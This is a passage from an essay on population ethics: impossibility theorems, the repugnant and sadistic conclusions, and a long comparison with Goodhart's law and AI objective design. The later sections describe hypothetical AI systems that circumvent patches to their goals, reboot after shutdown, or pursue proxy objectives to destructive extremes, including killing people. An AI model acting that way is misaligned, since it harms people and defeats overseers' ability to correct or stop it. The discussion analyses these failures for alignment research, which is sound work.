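Critical-level formulas with a positive c break the circle by ranking some populations of terrible lives above populations of good ones. The total view breaks it at the third step, because on that view four million lives at 2 are worth far more than 100 lives at 100. One could also reject the second step, where 30,010 people fall into torment so that four million can gain one unit each, but that means rejecting one of the small trade-offs that produce it, none of which adds or removes anyone.

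### A formula that avoids both conclusions

These theorems seem to leave no room for the formula that Sakamoto proposes. It avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while treating everyone alike, counting any gain without a loss as an improvement, never penalising a transfer that reduces inequality, and varying continuously with welfare in a population of fixed size. A simple version is

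V = T / (|T| + 1,000) + G

where T is total welfare. G is the geometric mean, the nth root of everyone's welfare multiplied together, but it counts as zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

Ten people at 100 score 0.5 + 100 = 100.5. Any number of people at 1 score less than 2, so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. The sadistic conclusion doesn't follow either, because adding good lives always gives a higher T than adding bad ones, and adding a bad life makes G zero.

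The formula violates a condition that Sakamoto calls monotonicity for the addition of zero well-being. Under this condition, if one person with zero well-being joins a population of people with good lives, large enough gains for the others can make up for the addition. Sakamoto proves that, given two mild assumptions about equality and efficiency, any continuous ranking that satisfies this condition and avoids the sadistic conclusion must imply the repugnant conclusion.

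Suppose that raising ten people's welfare from 100 to 200 would make up for adding one person at zero. Avoiding the sadistic conclusion requires that adding people slightly above zero be at least as good as adding people slightly below it, however many people are in each group. By continuity, adding one person at zero and adding two million at zero must then be equally good, so the same gain would make up for adding two million. Dividing the ten people's 2,000 units of welfare equally among everyone gives each person just under 0.001. That population is at least as good as the original ten at 100, and a slight gain for everyone makes it better.

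Giving up the condition has a serious drawback. If one person at zero joins the ten at 100, the score falls from 100.5 to 0.5. Sakamoto imagines a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people whose score a single such person would ruin. However happy the others became, the score would stay below 1, so a population of one person at welfare 1 would rank higher.

The formula also offers little protection in the real world. Some people who have already lived surely had lives at or below zero. If they count, G is zero whatever we do, and the formula ranks our options as the total view does. It then ranks adding 1,001 people at 1 above adding ten at 100.

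Sakamoto doesn't recommend the formula and describes its escape from the two conclusions as superficial. Escape becomes impossible again if a ranking must also avoid slightly weaker versions of them. The weak repugnant conclusion says that there is some positive welfare level, perhaps just above a critical level, at which a large enough population is better than any given population of happy people. The weak sadistic conclusion says that adding the worse of two populations can be better than adding the better one. Sakamoto proves that every continuous, efficient and minimally egalitarian ranking implies one or the other, provided that someone could be added to at least one population without making it better or worse.

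The proof first recovers separability, the condition that unaffected people can't influence a comparison. This follows from continuity, efficiency and the assumption that adding the better of two populations is never worse than adding the other. As in the argument for critical-level utilitarianism, a critical level for one population then holds for every population. We can add any number of people at that level to an excellent population without making it worse, and then give everyone the same welfare, just above that level, which yields the weak repugnant conclusion.

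One ranking is an exception because it always places the smaller population higher and so has no critical levels. Sakamoto considers this ranking plainly unacceptable. Without it, one must either keep separability and accept the weak repugnant conclusion, as critical-level utilitarians do, or give up separability.

### Repugnance with other people around

Spears and Budolfson argue that the usual definition of the repugnant conclusion makes the conclusion look easier to avoid than it is. The definition compares two complete populations with no members in common, but every real choice leaves some people unaffected, even if they are only the dead. Once the definition allows for such people, many more formulas imply the conclusion.

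*Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (Spears and Budolfson, 2019) gives an example in which the average view makes the repugnant choice and the total view doesn't. Ten people already exist, each with welfare of −10. We can add either ten people with excellent lives, at 9 each, or 10,000 people with barely good lives, at one millionth of a unit each. Adding the excellent lives brings the average to −0.5, while adding the barely good ones brings it to about −0.01, so the average view favours the barely good lives. The total view favours the excellent lives, because they bring the total to −10 rather than −99.99.

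Their theorem covers two kinds of formula. Aggregative formulas, which include the average, total and number-dampened views, become less and less sensitive to any fixed group as the rest of the population grows. With modest assumptions about the zero level, they all imply the very repugnant conclusion for additions. For example, suppose a million people have a welfare of 0.5. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average only to 0.501, while adding 100 million people at 1 and ten at −100 raises it to 0.995.

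Non-aggregative formulas can let tiny gains to the worst-off outweigh anything that happens to better-off people. For these formulas, Spears and Budolfson extend the definition again, so that tiny gains to existing people can replace barely good new lives. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of −101. We can add 100 people at 100, or add 100 people at −100 and raise each existing person by one unit. Asheim and Zuber's formula, with β = 0.99, scores these options at about −10,099 and −10,000, so the option that creates people in torment ranks higher.

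Spears and Budolfson argue that the repugnant conclusion can't help us choose between formulas, since every plausible formula implies some version of it. Sakamoto replies that the version with unaffected people isn't clearly counterintuitive, and that many acceptable formulas violate the assumptions about zero. These versions also need only one suitable background population. A formula that favours drab lives in a few strange settings may be preferable to one that favours them everywhere, even if neither avoids every bad case.

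In 2021, Zuber and 28 other researchers published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They objected only to dismissing a theory for this implication alone, without considering what the alternatives imply. Signing didn't commit anyone to the view that Z is better than A. The signatories included Ng and Asheim, who had both devised formulas that avoid the repugnant conclusion, and Tännsjö, who accepts it.

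### Populations of realistic size

The theorems also assume that populations can be as large as the proofs require. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) ask whether this matters for policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had warned that the choice between total and average welfare would greatly affect conclusions about climate policy. The three authors suggest that, given the facts about climate change, all the main formulas may favour the same response. They also argue that a ranking can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions if the conditions are restricted to a limited range of populations, though it leaves populations outside that range unranked.

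The total view illustrates this. Suppose that at most 300 billion people can live, and that lives at welfare level 3 or below count as barely good. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, while a population of barely good lives can have at most 900 billion. Within this population limit, the total view avoids the repugnant conclusion, and it already meets the other conditions in Arrhenius's theorem.

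The range of populations considered also matters for people who reject the total view but accept each small trade-off. In Thomas's reconstruction, large losses come from a series of one-unit steps. Suppose that at each step, raising one worse-off person makes up for lowering one better-off person by a unit, so the number of people doubles. Bringing 200 people from 100 down to 2 then takes 98 steps and ends with about 6 × 10³¹ people, so someone who accepts these trade-offs only for populations that could exist doesn't have to accept the final result.

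Arrhenius and colleagues argue that policymakers can set the impossibility results aside if policy requires only the bounded conditions and nobody can prove a similar theorem for them. They don't claim to have found the correct formula, and they call for more work on what the intuitions behind the conditions really are.

Bounded conditions also leave many smaller exploits in place. Sakamoto points out that the total view ranks 101 people at welfare level 1 above ten people at level 10, which requires no astronomical numbers. With similarly small numbers, the average view favors adding 99 people in torment to a population of one person who is slightly worse off, because this raises the average. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion within a range means only that some excellent population outranks every drab one in that range. Smaller excellent populations may still rank below a drab one.

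The amount of protection depends on where the limit lies. If 10¹⁷ people could live in the future, it would take more than 3 × 10¹⁵ people at welfare level 100 to outrank every possible population at level 3, so the ten billion excellent lives in A would again rank below a vast number of barely good ones.

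## How well Goodhart's law describes these failures

Keeping to populations of realistic size is also a standard remedy for one type of Goodhart failure. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four types in an online post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later defined them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Garrabrant's examples involve height and basketball. The table's last column adds the closest match among the population formulas.

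| Type | How the measure fails | Basketball example | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ | Choosing lives whose welfare we have overestimated |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases only | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Z on the total view |
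| Causal | Changing the measure leaves the goal unchanged | Someone practises basketball in order to grow taller | Moving births between cohorts |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | Players lie about their height | Andromedans breeding bland animals to shift our average |

The regressional type concerns estimates of welfare, whichever formula we use. Suppose a planner compares many designs for simple minds and picks the one with the highest estimated welfare. That estimate is probably too high, because designs whose welfare is overestimated are more likely to come first. If the planner estimates a welfare of 1 and the true level is −1, creating a trillion of these minds looks like a gain of a trillion units when it is a loss of a trillion. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about this type, and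 that any definition that includes it is very broad.

Z fits the extremal type. In everyday choices the number of people hardly changes, so a higher total usually means people are better off. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal failure to extrapolation, in which a rule that fits familiar cases breaks down far outside them.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen, and critics of Z could appeal to either. The measure may be a simplification whose error grows with distance, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. On Hurka's theory, the total view makes this mistake about the value of extra people. Alternatively, the relationship may change at a boundary, which on a superiority view is the point where lives stop containing the important goods.

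Many other exploits need no extremes. Averaging already fails with a hundred people in torment, and Grill's formula with only three people.

### Whether there is a goal for the formula to miss

Unlike a hospital target, a population formula usually has no separate goal it could fail to track, so a critic without a rival formula may seem to have nothing to compare it with.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows that the critic needs only a few assumptions. It uses a model from the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which true value depends on several features of the world and the proxy omits at least one. Every feature uses up resources, so maximising the proxy eventually pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

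In one example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and each starts at 3. Maximising happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 but reduces beauty to zero, so true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both had started at 2, the same policy would have slightly increased true value. Maximising a proxy can therefore beat doing nothing, even when it falls well short of the best available result.

The critic can show that the policy misses the best result by assuming only that, in the best worlds our resources allow, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. This requires a view about which worlds are best, but not a ranking of the others. Showing that the policy makes things worse than they are now does require some ranking, though it can have gaps. So someone who can't say how to rank all populations can still call Z a proxy failure.

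A defender of the total view will deny that the formula omits anything, because friendship and beauty count to the extent that they make lives better, and the sum already includes that. Neth's theorem doesn't settle this disagreement.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Their result doesn't apply directly to the total view, because the gap between total welfare and the value of a population isn't random. But people who think Z is worse than A are claiming that the total view fails in the strong sense, because increasing total welfare makes the outcome worse.

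### Patches and what they let through

*Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, a website about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, describes how the highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to be a strange extreme. For example, an early proposal was to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with molecular smiley faces. Making each face as small as possible allows the system to make the most faces.

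The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. Z closely fits this pattern. The total view values adding lives, so if lives with little welfare need few resources, it can favour a population made up of such lives. The average view gives no value to population size in itself, so with fixed resources its best population can be a single person.

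Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens when designers respond by forbidding the bad solution. In its example, a system that maximises human happiness plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise this, and each time they rule out a plan, the system considers the closest substitute: cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on the banned list, then paying humans to administer heroin.

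Some repairs fail in the way Goodhart's law describes. A critical level of 5 rules out a vast population at welfare 1, but not one at 6. If exact copies of a happy mind count only once, a planner can change the shade of a background object in each copy so that they all count. In other cases, the population used to exploit the repair is nothing like the one the repair was meant to rule out. Averaging rules out the vast population at welfare 1, but a planner can exploit it with a population of people in torment.

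Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* is relevant to this difference. He argues that merely knowing that maximising a proxy is harmful gives us some information about the true goal, and so gives an AI system reason to do something else. A commenter replied that, without knowing more about the goal, the system would just find a very different policy that also scores highly. Philosophers are in a similar position when they know little about the formula they want except that Z is bad.

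Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives two main reasons why simple fixes to some problems tend to recreate them elsewhere. The first is that an AI system keeps finding ways around obstacles to its plans, for instance by rebooting itself after a shutdown. This does not apply to a population formula, which has no plans. The second is that human values are complex, so the maximum of a simple formula is almost never what we want.

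The impossibility theorems cover every ranking, however complicated, so even a very long formula can't satisfy all their conditions. Complexity would explain only why short formulas keep failing. Arbital says that a patch-resistant problem may still have a solution, but population ethics has none unless we give up one of the conditions.

Arbital's argument also depends on values being complex. According to Arbital, if values were very simple, someone could state them in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be the one we wanted. Total utilitarians believe values are roughly that simple.

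### Whether a maximiser would go there

The strongest objection to the comparison is that an AI system maximising a score looks for the best available outcome, while critics of population formulas usually compare two outcomes, neither of which may be the best. If the system would never choose either, it may not matter much that the formula ranks them badly.

Suppose we have 1,210 billion units of resources, and a person who receives r units has a welfare of 10√r − 10. We subtract a fixed 10 for the burden of meeting a person's basic needs, so a life is worth living only if the person receives more than one unit.

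These resources are exactly enough for population A, since each of its 10 billion people needs 121 units to reach welfare 100. They are also enough for 1,000 billion people at welfare 1, who need 1.21 units each. Both populations have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, but many others that the resources could support have a higher total. The highest comes from giving each person 4 units, which supports 302.5 billion people at welfare 10, for a total of 3,025 billion. A planner who started with the population at welfare 1 and maximised total welfare would move towards fewer and better lives.

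When someone raised this objection in an online discussion, Armstrong answered that a series of changes that each raise the total can lead from the present to a repugnant world. The objector replied that much better options would be available at every step, so a maximiser would choose one of those instead. In the example, a planner could go from A to a population at welfare 1.1, with a total of about 1,080 billion, without the total ever falling, but she would have to leave about two thirds of the resources unused when welfare passed 10.

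The objection depends on what kinds of minds are possible. Suppose engineers design one whose welfare is 10√r − 1. Total welfare is then highest when each mind gets 0.04 units. This supports 30,250 billion minds at welfare 1, for a total ten times the best total for humans. One of these minds could reach a welfare of 109 with 121 units, but on the total view it is better to use those units to create 3,025 minds at welfare 1.

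In this model, the best level of welfare always equals the fixed cost. If engineers reduce the cost to 0.1, the best level falls to 0.1 and the total rises tenfold again. A maximiser would then move towards a population like Z.

A barely contented human needs roughly as many resources as a happy one, but the person who raised the objection conceded that a rat, or a molecular-scale mind designed by an AI, might need far fewer. He could imagine a measure on which 50 happy rats outweigh one happy human. He thought the practical danger was vast numbers of happy but simple minds, and Armstrong agreed.

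In *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, Armstrong points out that a formula can imply the repugnant conclusion without recommending that anyone build Z. His example multiplies average welfare by the logarithm of population size. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, enough drab lives outrank any excellent population, but they need more resources. Here is what several formulas would choose in the example, if nobody else existed:

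| Formula | Best human population | Best population of the new minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 302.5 billion at 10 | 30,250 billion at 1 |
| Critical level of 5 | About 134 billion at 20 | About 840 billion at 11 |
| Average view | One person at about 11 million | One mind at about 11 million |
| Average times logarithm | Seven people at about 4.2 million | Seven minds at about 4.2 million |

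The last two formulas create something like Nozick's utility monster, partly because the example lets welfare rise without limit. If no human's welfare could exceed 100, Armstrong's formula would select population A.

Critical-level utilitarianism does surprisingly well by this standard. With a critical level of 5, the best lives in the model stay above 10 no matter how low the fixed cost falls. It also ranks some populations in torment above populations of good lives, although a maximiser with a free choice would create neither.

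Planners don't always have a free choice, though. If the only options are ten terrible lives and 1,000 good ones at welfare 4, how the formula ranks those two still matters, even if it would rank some unavailable option higher. The ranking also matters to anyone who wants to know which outcome is better, whether or not they can bring it about. The objection is therefore stronger against the analogy with Goodhart's law than against the counterexamples.

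### Objectives for AI systems

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) predicts that an AI system maximising total welfare would create the largest possible population of lives barely worth living, and that one maximising average welfare would keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. In the model above, the first prediction holds only when the fixed cost of supporting a life is close to zero.

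The paper also describes a general welfare function with one setting for aversion to inequality and another for the importance of population size. Even a system devoted to human welfare would have settings that some people disagree with, and those settings might be far from what the average person would choose.

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley draws a stronger conclusion from the impossibility theorems. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), he argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict sense, which rank every outcome against every other. Any such function must violate at least one strong ethical intuition. He instead proposes uncertain objectives, which could leave some outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to several complete rankings.

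The theorems set a minimum amount of uncertainty. Suppose our principles require population A to be worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than D, and D worse than A. Every complete ranking violates at least one of these requirements. A system that spreads its confidence over several rankings must therefore give at least one requirement a probability of 1/4 or more of being false. For a cycle of n populations, the minimum is 1/n.

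To avoid contradicting any of the four comparisons, a system with an incomplete ranking has to leave at least two of them open. If it left only one open, the other three would together imply the wrong answer to it.

How much this helps depends on what the system does with its uncertainty. If it gives each of the four requirements a 75% chance of being true, which is possible, and always moves to the population more likely to be better, it will cycle through the same populations. If it instead averages the scores from different rankings, it again has a single complete ranking, to which the theorems apply. Incomplete rankings have the same weakness as critical ranges, since a series of changes that are each "not worse" can leave everyone worse off. The proposal makes most sense for a system that stops and asks people when its rankings disagree.

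Later work has taken up parts of this idea. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites Eckersley's theorems when discussing whether people can control advanced AI. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns systems that act on behalf of their users, also cites him and allows objectives to be partially ordered. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether one powerful system should maximise humanity's combined preferences. Comparing utility between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply, and several systems with different purposes would probably be more efficient.

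*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems must be uncertain if they are to defer to humans. It also proposes that commands to shut down take strict priority over every other task. This priority has the same structure as a superiority view and a similar problem under risk. Unless the system ignores very small probabilities, it should give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in the chance that it will obey such a command.

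### Whether the total view is the one at fault

Huemer (2008) argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that our reaction to Z is mistaken. Beyond a certain size, all large numbers feel much the same to us. We also tend to ask which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people live in each. And we can easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2, though the comparison depends on the difference.

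We are also bad at judging what small quantities add up to. Huemer asks how thick a sheet of paper would be after 50 folds if it started a thousandth of an inch thick. Most people guess less than a hundred feet, but the answer is about 18 million miles. He suspects that people make a similar error when they think no number of mildly good lives could be worth as much as a million excellent ones.

Huemer tests this by using smaller numbers. Many people think that no amount of mild pleasure could be as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Yet a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than a single second of ecstasy. Huemer concludes that we make the original judgment because we fail to grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last.

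Besides psychology, Huemer appeals to what he calls the modal Pareto principle: if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, the first is better. This supports dominance addition, the claim that a world gets better if the original people all gain and others with good lives join them. The original people would prefer the change, and so would the newcomers, who would rather live than not. Someone who thinks that nonexistence can't be worse for a person may doubt that the newcomers would prefer it, but Huemer replies that the original people still gain.

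If Huemer is right, Goodhart's law applies to our intuitions, which track value well enough in familiar cases but fail at extremes, while the formula remains correct. We can't determine whether the intuitions or the formula are at fault just from their conflict in extreme cases. Smaller cases are better evidence because nobody needs to imagine a trillion lives to judge them, and they count heavily against averaging and against Grill's formula.

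Some cases involving few people also count against the total view. A commenter on Armstrong's post about fixed resources rejects Huemer's kind of explanation because the total view's principles have repugnant results even with two people, when someone kills one and replaces her with the other. Armstrong adds in the same discussion that an average utilitarian can be consistent about large numbers and still reject Z.

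Chappell, who wrote about the sadistic conclusion with Meissner and MacAskill, accepts that the puzzles are real but denies that they are unique to utilitarianism. Any complete moral theory needs an account of how much people's welfare matters and what to do under uncertainty. In his view, other theories often seem to do better only because they lack such an account.

His main example is the view that creating happy people is neutral. He argues that it implies a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for people now alive could make up for human extinction. He asks readers who would accept this because they would enjoy the party to imagine that Cleopatra had made the same choice two thousand years ago.

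He finds the same puzzle within a single life, as in the choice between Haydn and the oyster. We can't avoid it there by treating extra good moments as neutral, because then an early death would do no harm.

One commenter replied that neutrality favours extinction only if existing people don't want humanity to continue, and most do want it to. This reply makes humanity's survival depend on what the present generation happens to want, which was Chappell's complaint about Cleopatra. His argument is weaker as a defence of the total view in particular. The theorems prove that every complete ranking has some unwelcome implication, but not that all the implications are equally bad. Chappell still hopes that some adjustment to the theory of value will avoid the repugnant conclusion.
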